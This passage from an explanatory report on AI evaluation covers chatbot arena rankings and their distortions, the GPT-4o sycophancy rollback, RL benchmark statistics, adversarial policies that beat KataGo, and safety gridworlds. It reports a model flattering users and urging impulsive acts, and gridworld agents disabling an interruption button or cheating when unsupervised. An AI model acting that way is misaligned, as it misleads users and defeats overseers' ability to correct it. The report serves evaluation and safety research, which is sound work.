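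The penalty can also affect which models people choose. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used LMArena votes to model the choice between systems and found that proprietary models gave better answers but refused more, which let weaker open models compete for users with risky requests. A developer that loosens its refusals can therefore gain votes and users without making its model more capable.

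### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The company withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. According to OpenAI, the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about users' mental health.

OpenAI said in a short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. As a result, the model was "overly supportive but disingenuous". On 2 May 2025, OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, with details of the training and the decision to release the model.

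OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to rate each answer. This update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the new reward and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company didn't say how much of the problem came from the new reward.

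Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how they used the product. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in its tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users.

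OpenAI trusted the good numbers over a few testers' impressions, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The trial probably measured what it was meant to measure, since users did like the model. OpenAI's mistake was to treat that as enough reason to release it. Users' opinions were still useful, because their feedback helped expose the problem once everyone had the update. But a small trial of first impressions was a poor way to find out whether constant agreement was good for people, and most arena votes are also first impressions. OpenAI later said it would let problems such as deception and hallucination block a release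 even when user trials looked good.

### What exams miss

Preference data has advantages over fixed exams. Exam questions can leak into a model's training data, and developers can prepare their models for them. An arena gets fresh prompts every day from people who want something done, including vague requests and follow-up questions that an examiner wouldn't think to write. Voters also notice faults that an answer key doesn't cover. A correct answer is of little use if it buries the one relevant sentence under ten others, or solves a slightly different problem. In its factuality study, Arena argues that rewarding style isn't wrong in itself because communicating well is part of a chatbot's job, and that seems right.

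Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* collects votes in an even more natural setting. Scale Labs, the company's research arm, says its chat application occasionally offers people a comparison during their normal conversations, and they can skip it or opt out altogether. In a Scale AI ranking from early 2026, the version of GPT-5.2 tuned for chat tied for first, while a version set to medium reasoning effort came eleventh. An exam in advanced mathematics would probably have reversed that order, but both results would be valid because most people don't ask for proofs.

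Who asks the question also matters. In November 2025, LMArena launched Arena Expert, a ranking based on the 5.5% of prompts that show the most specific knowledge and the deepest reasoning. Voters don't have to prove their qualifications, but people who can ask such questions should be better at spotting a bad answer. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared 139 models on general and expert prompts, with style control applied to both.

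Some models that scored nearly the same on general prompts scored far apart on expert prompts. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1460 on general prompts and Grok 4.1 scored 1465. On expert prompts, they scored 1545 and 1440, so Claude would be expected to win about 65% of votes between them. Models that reason at length before answering typically gained 15 points on expert prompts, while the others typically lost 9. But there were large exceptions, and the version of Opus 4.5 that did not reason at length had the biggest gain, 85 points.

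Expert votes partly solve the problem of voters who can't recognise an error. But they are still preferences, and an expert can be charmed by an answer or be too busy to check it. They also take much longer to collect, because only about one prompt in 18 qualifies.

### AI judges

A cheap alternative is to have a language model choose the better answer. AI judges can compare thousands of answers in the time it takes to recruit a few experts. But on 30 September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges chose their own answers 70% more often than people did. For example, if people chose a model's answers in 40% of battles, the same model acting as judge would choose them in 68%.

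The comparison with people matters because a strong model may choose its own answers simply because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) warns that self-preference is hard to separate from other causes. The paper identifies a flaw in how researchers usually measure self-preference and estimates that correcting the flaw could reduce measurement error by 89.6%. Human votes give Arena a useful baseline, but people and models may also disagree for reasons unrelated to who wrote the answer. The 70% is therefore best read as a warning against letting a model judge comparisons that include its own answers.

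AI judges also disagree with people about refusals. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that AI judges rated ethical refusals much more favourably than human users did, but found no such difference for refusals on technical grounds. A cautious model could therefore rank higher with AI judges than with human voters for the same answers. AI judges are not necessarily a good guide to how a model should refuse, however. *Let Them Down Easy!* also tested six reward models, the AI judges that developers use in training, and found that they undervalued the partial answers that people liked much better than flat refusals.

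## How selection, data access and money distort arena rankings

A developer that knows what voters like can build a model to please them and enter it in the arena. Meta did this, and in April 2025 it released a different model from the one that had earned a high score.

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced the Llama 4 models on 5 April. It promoted Maverick, the larger of the two available models, partly by reporting that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, as Arena was then called. That version ranked second for text, or fifth with style control, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When LMArena tested the version that people could download, it ranked 32nd.

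On 8 April LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, in which the model gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also said that Meta had not interpreted the rules as it expected developers to, and that it would change the rules.

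Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate allegation that the company had trained on test questions. He said the uneven quality users reported was due to hosting services still setting up the models. When Yann LeCun left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

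The arena score of 1417 fairly summarized real votes on the experimental version of Llama 4, but anyone who chose Llama 4 because of that score got a different model.

### Private tests before release

Later that month, researchers from Cohere Labs, Princeton, MIT and elsewhere published a study of more than two million Arena battles and argued that the rules favoured a few large companies. As The Decoder pointed out, Cohere led the work and had a stake in the result because it sells its own language models. LMArena, the operator, answered many of the charges one by one in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

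The first charge concerned the unreleased models that appear in battles under codenames. The researchers sampled battles between January and March 2025 and worked out which company had made each one. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon, but none from a university. Meta had 16 more on the leaderboard for questions about images, for a total of 43. A developer could see how all its variants had done, release the best one, and leave the others off the public ranking.

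The researchers suspected that this had been going on for some time. An experimental Gemini model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and a second Gemini model took the lead a day later. Google could hardly have developed a new model in a week, so it had probably been testing several at once.

LMArena didn't dispute the count of 27, but it objected to the suggestion that its policy was secret. It had published its rules for unreleased models on 1 March 2024, and it said that any developer could enter as many variants as its capacity allowed. Since January, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. That weakens the charge of favouritism, but the published rules may not have made it obvious to a small laboratory that it could enter a dozen variants, and LMArena agreed to say so explicitly.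 Private testing was routine by the time of LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*, which counted over 300 pre-release tests alongside some 400 public models.

### What the best of 27 gains by luck

Every arena score has a margin of error, so a developer that tests many variants and keeps only the highest score tends to end up with one that overstates the model's ability.

The two sides disagreed about the size of this effect. The researchers simulated it, and in one passage they reported a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while in another they reported about 50 points from testing 20. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note in support of LMArena's position, objected that they had drawn scores from a bell curve instead of simulating votes, and that the width they chose for the curve determined the result. LMArena put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000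 votes.

The effect is easy to estimate. Gemini 4 Argon's score in October 2026 had a margin of ±9 on 4,892 votes, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. Suppose that a developer enters several identical copies of a model, each with independent, normally distributed errors of that size. The best score will then be too high, on average, by:

expected excess = c × 4.6 points

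The multiplier c depends only on the number of copies.

| Identical copies tested | c | Expected excess of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.1 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 9.2 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 10.3 points |

The last row is close to LMArena's own figure. Choosing the best of 10 identical copies would add 100 points only if the standard deviation of their scores were 65 points, far more than for any model with thousands of votes. LMArena's figure is therefore a much better estimate of the gain from luck alone than 100 points.

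Nine extra points raise a model's expected share of votes against an equally good model from 50% to only 51.3%, which no user would notice. But they could easily decide which company ranks first, since only four points separated first and second place in late autumn 2026. With only 1,000 votes, the minimum for a place on the leaderboard, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high.

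The researchers also tried this on the real platform. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling LMArena that they were the same. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped, since each was about 20 points either way. A 17-point gap is what one would expect from chance, but anyone who could pick the higher score would still move ahead of four other models. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap that wide, so part of it was probably a real difference.

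### Why fresh votes remove the luck but not the advantage

Votes cast after a model's release reduce the bias from selection. A variant that got lucky in private testing is no more likely than any other to be lucky again, so a score calculated only from the new votes would not have this bias. If the old votes stay in the calculation, the new ones dilute them. An excess of 9 points on 4,892 votes falls by half when the number of votes doubles, and to about 1.5 points when it reaches 30,000. This works only if the developer releases the same model that it tested. It also takes time, and companies quote their scores on launch day, before the new votes have had much effect.

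Variants are usually not identical, however. A developer might train one to be brief and another to be chatty, and voters may really prefer one of them. Suppose that 27 variants differ in true strength with a standard deviation of 20 points, and that the measurement error is still 4.6. The top scorer will then land about 41 points above the average variant. About 39 of those points reflect a real preference among voters and 2 are luck, so new votes would reduce its lead only to about 39.

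LMArena argues that a good benchmark is meant to help developers find their best model, which then gives users a model that people like. The argument is strong when voters' tastes are a good guide to what users need, but weaker when a variant wins with long, cheerful answers, as the experimental Maverick seems to have done.

Private testing can also be unfair to other developers. In another of the researchers' simulations, a company with several private variants overtook a rival that had entered only one model, even though the rival's models were slightly stronger on average. The company came out ahead mainly because it had more chances to find a model that suited the voters, but a reader would have concluded that it made better models.

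### Battles as training data

Developers that host their own models also see the prompts that Arena sends them, so a company learns more about what Arena's users ask when its models appear in more battles. The researchers estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of battles, while no model from Reka, a start-up, ever exceeded 3.3%. Private variants add to a company's share. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

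LMArena said it showed the best models more often to improve users' experience, and that the biggest laboratories happened to make many of them. It also rejected the figure of 8.8% for open-source models' share because the calculation left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. LMArena's own statistics put the share of open models at 40.9%. The dispute was mostly about what counts as open. LMArena's definition is more useful for someone who just wants to download a model, but it doesn't change the position of OpenAI and Google.

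To find out whether training on Arena data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples coming from Arena. They tested the copies on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copies beat a small Llama model in 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons. The last figure is 112% higher than the first, a gain that became one of the study's best-known claims. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the copy with the most Arena data scored 65.9%, slightly below the 66.5% scored by the copy with none.

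LMArena correctly objected that no humans voted in this experiment, so it could not establish a 112% gain on Arena itself. The percentage also sounds more dramatic than the change it describes, since the model went from losing badly to an older small model to matching it. Training on Arena conversations still very likely helps a model on Arena, though this experiment couldn't measure by how much. Arena-Hard rankings correlate closely with Arena's, and many prompts recur. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January 2025.

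Some experienced users had already noticed that the rankings didn't match their own experience. The Decoder reported that Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, became "a bit suspicious" when a Gemini model that had done less well in his own use led the ranking by a wide margin. He had found Claude 3.5, which ranked much lower, among the best for everyday work. His experience can't show why the ranking differed from it, and his needs are hardly typical of Arena's users.

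### Models that left without notice

The researchers also found that Arena had cut 205 of 243 models to almost no battles without announcing it, while its official list of retired models had only 47 names. By their count, most models of both kinds had become inactive, with open-weight models faring slightly worse (87.8%) than proprietary ones (80%).

Retiring a model can affect the scores of those that remain, because the Bradley-Terry fit pools old and new votes even though the prompts change over time. For example, Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model with excellent Russian that Arena retired in 2023 would have received little credit for it, yet its old results would still have influenced the scores of the models it was compared with.

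The researchers simulated an extreme case with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% of the time on the second. When the second kind became more common after D had left, the four models ended up in a different order than they did when D kept competing. This shows that retirements can change a ranking, but real models rarely differ this much between tasks, and the simulation doesn't measure how far off Arena's ranking was. In its reply, LMArena didn't contest the count of 205 and promised to mark retired models clearly.

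### The rules in October 2026

Arena has since changed several of the disputed rules. The table compares what people asked for or promised in 2025 with Arena's leaderboard policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Issue | Asked for or promised in 2025 | Policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of private variants | The researchers wanted a limit | Several allowed, within Arena's capacity |
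| Scores of unreleased variants | The researchers wanted them all to stay public | Arena gives them privately to the developer |
| Scores from pre-release votes | LMArena promised a "provisional" mark until 2,000 fresh votes, if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel | A "preliminary" mark for any model tested anonymously, until it has "enough" fresh votes |
| Retired models | LMArena promised to mark them | Public list |
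| Share of battles | The researchers wanted a fairer distribution | Usually equal for public models, with adjustments |

LMArena introduced the preliminary mark on 18 September 2025. The mark covers more models than LMArena had promised, but the policy no longer specifies a number of votes. Ten days earlier, under the policy in LMArena (2025), higher-scoring models still got more battles, so the move towards equal shares came later.

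Arena's clearest response to Llama 4 is to set conditions for models that users can try by name on Arena before their general release. The developer must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release, commit publicly to releasing it within two weeks of the score, and keep it available for at least 30 days. If the released model differs, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can be retested. Developers also can't cancel the test of a public model that is doing badly.

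Arena did not adopt the researchers' two main demands, a limit on private variants and publication of every result. Developers can therefore still test many variants and publish only the best score, though a careful reader can now see when a score is preliminary. Arena also still gives developers conversation data from tests of their unreleased models, to help them improve. Its policy guarantees only that 20% of battles will be between public models, so up to 80% may include an unreleased one.

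### Dishonest votes and convenient entries

The practices described so far fall within Arena's rules or, in Meta's case, a contested reading of them. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) studied deliberate manipulation, using about 100,000 public Arena votes on 55 models. It simulated the effects of dishonest voting, prompts chosen to favor one model, and extra models entered to change the balance of the field. Each type of manipulation raised some models by 15 to 20 places. Combining slanted prompts with extra entries raised the most susceptible model by 45 places.

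These are the largest effects. Extra entries alone moved the average model by fewer than three places, and only nine of the 55 models gained more than ten places from the combination. Models just below a tight cluster of competitors moved most easily, because a few points took them past many others at once. The simulated manipulation was also large, involving up to 10,000 votes, about as many as the second most-tested model in the data had received in total.

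The number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes in the ranking. On Arena's main text ranking, which had more than 7.9 million votes by August 2026, the same proportion would be about 790,000. The search and code leaderboards have far fewer votes, so they are easier to manipulate. Fleisig and colleagues provide evidence that the ranking method is fragile, but not that anyone has exploited it. They did not tamper with any live ranking, and their main results for dishonest voting assume that manipulators can identify the anonymous models.

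A company that enters many models may also change the order of its competitors, even without any bad intent. Including one company's family of models moved other models by up to four places relative to one another, although random variation explains part of this.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest that an arena could require verified accounts, look for voters whose choices consistently help one model, and stop people from viewing many battles without voting. It could also refuse large batches of similar models, and group similar prompts and weight each group equally so that a large number of similar prompts would have less influence. They also tested a scoring change that gives more weight to wins by strong models. This cut the largest gain from extra entries from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81, so the change would deter attempts at the largest gains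 but not small ones.

In January 2026 Arena began applying its existing vote filters more consistently. The rankings barely changed, although Arena warned that models with few votes might see larger swings. This result is mildly reassuring, but it can't rule out manipulation that the filters don't detect, such as honest votes on carefully chosen prompts.

### The companies on the list are also customers

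Arena is free for voters and makes money by selling evaluations to AI laboratories and other businesses, a service it introduced in September 2025. By December the service's annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was $30 million, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). At the end of June 2026, Angelopoulos announced that it had passed $100 million. Customers pay for what they use rather than for a fixed subscription, so revenue could fall as quickly as it rose.

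Customers get detailed analysis of how their models perform with Arena's users. Arena says the evaluations help them "shape and improve their future products". Angelopoulos has said that the company competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which supply the human feedback that developers use to refine their models. A laboratory can therefore pay Arena to learn what its users like, adjust its model to suit them, and then quote the higher Arena score at launch. This need not involve cheating, but it favours companies that can afford it and gives Arena a commercial interest in developers caring about their rank.

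Arena responds that votes decide the rankings. In a 2025 introduction to its users, LMArena said that it treated all models the same in evaluation. Angelopoulos described the platform as "free and independent" and its work with laboratories as open. The company also claims "structural neutrality", which TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* contrasted with the source of the company's funding.

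There is no public evidence that Arena has altered a score for a customer, and it has good reason not to, since nobody would pay for a ranking that had lost its credibility. But concern for reputation isn't always enough to keep ratings sound. Credit-rating agencies also depend on their reputations and take fees from the companies whose bonds they grade, and before the 2008 financial crisis they gave top grades to many mortgage securities that later failed.

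Outsiders can check Arena's arithmetic more easily than the company's decisions, such as how many private variants a developer may test, which voters to exclude, when to retire a model, and when a preliminary score has enough fresh votes. If Arena published a list of its paying customers and the number of private variants each had tested, outsiders could see whether those decisions favour those customers.

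## What scores in games and simulators measure

The rules of a game or simulator determine the score, so an agent can't raise it by pleasing voters. A score from one episode means little on its own, so researchers combine scores across games, training runs and opponents. Each way of combining them can hide failures.

### Return and the human-normalised score

The sum of an episode's rewards is its return. Agents usually give later rewards less weight during training, but researchers report the plain sum.

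Raw returns from different games are not comparable. A perfect return in Atari's Pong is 21, while a good one in Skiing is about −4,000. Researchers therefore rescale each game's return:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

An agent that presses buttons at random gets 0%, and an average human player gets 100%.

*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) lists raw scores on 57 Atari games for the agent it introduces, also called Agent57, and for MuZero, an earlier DeepMind program. The table applies the formula to one of MuZero's best games and its four worst.

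| Game | Random | Human | MuZero | MuZero, normalised | Agent57, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 364 | 16,927 | 4,549,994 | 27,469% | 1,812% |
| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 0.4 | 0% | 221% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 0 | 0% | 197% |
| Solaris | 1,236 | 12,327 | 57 | −11% | 387% |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −29,968 | −101% | 101% |
| Average | | | | 5,472% | 544% |

MuZero's average on the five games is ten times Agent57's, although MuZero did no better than random play on four of them. Across all 57 games, MuZero still had the higher average, 5,662% against 4,766%, but it beat the human score on only 51 games, while Agent57 beat the human score on every game. Badia and colleagues also reported an average that limits each game's score to between 0% and 100%. By that measure, Agent57 scored 100% and MuZero 89.9%.

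The human reference score is also stronger in some games than in others. In Skiing, it is close to the best possible result. In Double Dunk, a basketball game, the human did only 2.2 points better than random play, so each extra point an agent scores adds 45 percentage points to its normalised score.

AI agents can already beat an average person at Atari games. Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to do this on every game, which is about 41 years of continuous play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes an agent that needed 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. Researchers still use the games to compare learning methods.

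### Too few training runs

Running the same training method twice produces two different agents, because the initial settings and the exploratory moves are partly random. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that researchers typically trained only 3 to 10 agents per task because training takes so much computing. Five runs on each of about 50 Atari games can take over 1,000 days on one graphics processor.

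"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" tests how much benchmark results vary when each algorithm is trained only a few times. It uses 100 training runs of each of five algorithms on 26 Atari games, and repeatedly draws small samples from those runs, treating each sample as a published experiment. The median score across games varied so much that it took 50 to 100 runs to estimate precisely. One algorithm, DER, was probably better than a rival that had beaten it in the published results. Even with 100 runs in each set, two sets of runs of the same algorithm could have medians that differed by 20%.

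Some papers also reported the best score reached during training instead of the final score. This inflates results for the same reason that picking the best of 27 arena variants does. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER this way, its score far exceeded the published score of CURL, a supposedly better algorithm whose developers had scored it similarly.

They recommended three remedies that work with a handful of runs.

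- **An interval around the overall score.** Bootstrap it, as Arena once did with votes, but resample the runs for each game separately.
- **The interquartile mean.** Pool the normalised scores from all runs and games, drop the top and bottom quarters, and average the rest.
- **A performance profile.** Plot the share of runs that exceed each possible score.

Suppose eight runs score 0, 0, 40, 80, 90, 150, 400 and 5,000%. The mean is 720%, nearly all of it due to one run. The interquartile mean is 90%, a much better summary of a typical run. But it would also be 90% if the two zeros were 40s, so it is a poor guide for anyone worried about failure. Agarwal and colleagues offer the optimality gap for that purpose. It is the average shortfall from 100%, which is 36 points here.

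Many claims of progress looked weaker after this analysis. On one popular set of simulated robot tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had supposedly improved on.

An interval around an average shrinks as researchers add runs, but the differences between single runs remain, so the interval doesn't show how much they vary. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On one task, swinging a pendulum upright, 30% of runs with the widely used algorithm PPO failed. Those failures fell below even the range of one standard deviation around the average. Tanaka and Mahmood suggest reporting the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs, which is more useful to a company that will train one controller and install it.

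### Levels the agent has never seen

An Atari game presents nearly the same situations every time, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of moves. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games designed to detect such memorisation. A program generates new levels for each game. Agents train on a limited set of levels, usually 500, and are then tested on levels drawn from the full range the program can generate.

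Most agents did much worse on new levels than on the levels they had trained on, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close that gap. In another experiment, agents played the levels in a fixed order, starting from the first level each time, much as in Atari, and became competent at the first several levels in most games. When Cobbe and colleagues shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

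Testing on unseen levels is a clear improvement, but the same program generates the training and test levels. It isn't designed to make the agent lose, whereas an opponent may try to do so.

### Policies that beat KataGo

In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a free program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. Before each move it searches possible continuations, and it plays better when it searches more positions, or "visits".

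In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs called adversarial policies solely to beat KataGo. Each policy played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's neural network about any position but had no access to the network's internal settings. It began against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones.

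The first policy won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the policy was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result, and the policy lost all 1,000 games.

A second policy, trained against the patched program, exposed a deeper flaw. The policy gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

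| KataGo's search per move | Games | Second policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the passing patch | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits, with the patch | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits, without the patch | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so extra search is hardly a practical defence.

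Yet the policy plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned its strategy by studying its games. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot, and he won even after giving the bot nine free stones, normally an overwhelming advantage. With no further training, the policy won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

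A rating summarises results against the opponents a player has met. If KataGo beat 99 ordinary programs every time and always lost to this policy, it would still win 99% of its games and rank first. The rating would correctly describe its usual performance but would not bound its worst-case performance. A single scale also could not rank all the players consistently. The policy's 97.3% win rate against KataGo implies a lead of about 620 Elo points, so it should rank far above KataGo, yet it also belongs below amateurs whom KataGo would easily beat.

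Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Their attack also took a lot of computing, about 14% as much as KataGo's training. But Go seemed a good place to find robust programs, because every opponent is trying to win. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited these flaws.

### Three attempts at a defence

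In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original attacking policy won none of 50 games against a new version of KataGo, even when that version used only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the policy further, it won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions and tried two more. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's neural network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. If KataGo misjudged rings because it processed the board piece by piece, the new network might have corrected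 the error.

| Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, against the last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, against a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All five attacks used some form of the ring. Another policy exploited a different weakness in the December 2023 version, getting it to give away two stones for no benefit, and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

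The defences had some effect, since the newly trained attacker in the fourth row won only 4% of games when the defended program used 4,096 visits. Learning to resist known attacks also took much less computing than finding them, by a factor of 18 in the nine-round experiment. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but their new attackers beat every program they tested, often after far less training than the defender had received. The programs date from 2024 or earlier, so these results don't settle whether a current Go program would resist such attacks.

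### Rating players who beat one another in a circle

KataGo, the policy and the amateurs form a cycle, which no single list of strengths can represent. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) had already analysed a cycle that earlier researchers observed among ordinary Go programs. That cycle consisted of an older program called Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, one using a network that suggests moves and the other a network that judges positions.

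| Result | Actual | Elo prediction | Extended Elo prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position-judging AlphaGo beats move-suggesting AlphaGo | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Move-suggesting AlphaGo beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats position-judging AlphaGo | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues show that this kind of rating can reproduce a set of win rates exactly when, for every three players, the log-odds that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A add up to zero. In a cycle all three log-odds are positive, so they can't add up to zero.

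Their extension gives each player two more numbers, u and v, besides the rating r:

log-odds that A beats B = r_A − r_B + (u_A × v_B − v_A × u_B)

The term in brackets can favour A over B, B over C and C over A. Adding parameters will improve the fit to almost any set of results, so the close match in the table is only modest evidence that the method would predict the results of new games.

Balduzzi and colleagues also proposed a method, Nash averaging, to stop duplicate entries from distorting a ranking. It treats evaluation as a game between two players, who each choose which agents or tasks to enter. An agent's score is its expected result against the best mixture of choices. Identical agents or tasks split the weight that one of them would get in that mixture, so adding copies doesn't change the scores. On the Atari results of the time, Nash averaging ranked humans level with the best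 agents, while the usual averages had ranked the agents higher.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) found that Nash averaging had some counter-intuitive effects, and that people could still manipulate the extended Elo rating by adding copies. Elo can also fail when there are no cycles. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, Elo implies that A beats C 69% of the time. If A actually beats C 95% of the time, the players have a clear order, but no set of Elo ratings fits all three win rates. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games are like this, with a consistent order but differences in strength that don't add up as Elo assumes. The adversarial policies show that exceptions to a consistent order can be severe.

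### Scoring safety apart from reward

An agent can also get a high official score while doing something its designers would object to. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced small grid-based games that measure this directly. Each game gives the agent a reward and also evaluates it with a hidden performance function, which represents what the designers want.

In one game, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step. A box blocks the short route, and taking that route means pushing the box into a corner, which can't be undone. A second score, hidden from the agent, also subtracts 10 points for pushing the box there. If the short route takes 5 steps and a careful route takes 7, the agent earns 45 points for the short route and 43 for the careful one, so it learns to take the short one. On the hidden score, the short route gets 35 points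 and the careful route still gets 43.

Another game has a tile that interrupts the agent half the time and a button that disables the interruption. The agent earns more reward by pressing the button, but the designers want it to leave the button alone. In a third game, a supervisor punishes the agent for taking a forbidden shortcut but is present in only half of the episodes, and the agent can tell when the supervisor is there.

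Leike and colleagues tested two standard learning algorithms of the time. In these games, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden score. The researchers said this was unsurprising, since the algorithms had no way to detect the hidden score. The result is still useful because it shows that both agents would have looked successful on a chart of reward alone.

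Researchers now run language-model agents in the same games. In one set of results from *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), agents averaged 46 points, with hardly any variation, in a game about avoiding water, and −34 in a game that tests how agents cope when conditions change.

The hidden score depends on a judgement about what to count. One game offers the agent whisky, which earns 5 points but makes most of its later moves random. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* uses the ordinary reward as the safety score for this game. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) subtracts the 5 points, so the same behaviour gets a lower safety score.

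Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, gives the agent separate signals for reward and cost. Simulated robots move to a target, press buttons or push a box among hazards, earning rewards for progress and incurring costs for unsafe contact. The aim is to earn the highest average return while keeping the average cost per episode below a limit, which OpenAI set at 25 in its own tests. Standard algorithms that ignored the costs earned the most reward, so they would have ranked first by reward alone, but they went well over the limit. Versions that adjusted a penalty for cost during training stayed close to the limit but earned less.

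A limit on average cost can still allow a disastrous episode. Nine episodes with no cost and one with a cost of 250 average 25, which would meet a limit of 25. The cost also covers only the hazards that the designers thought to include.

### Interactive tests in late 2026

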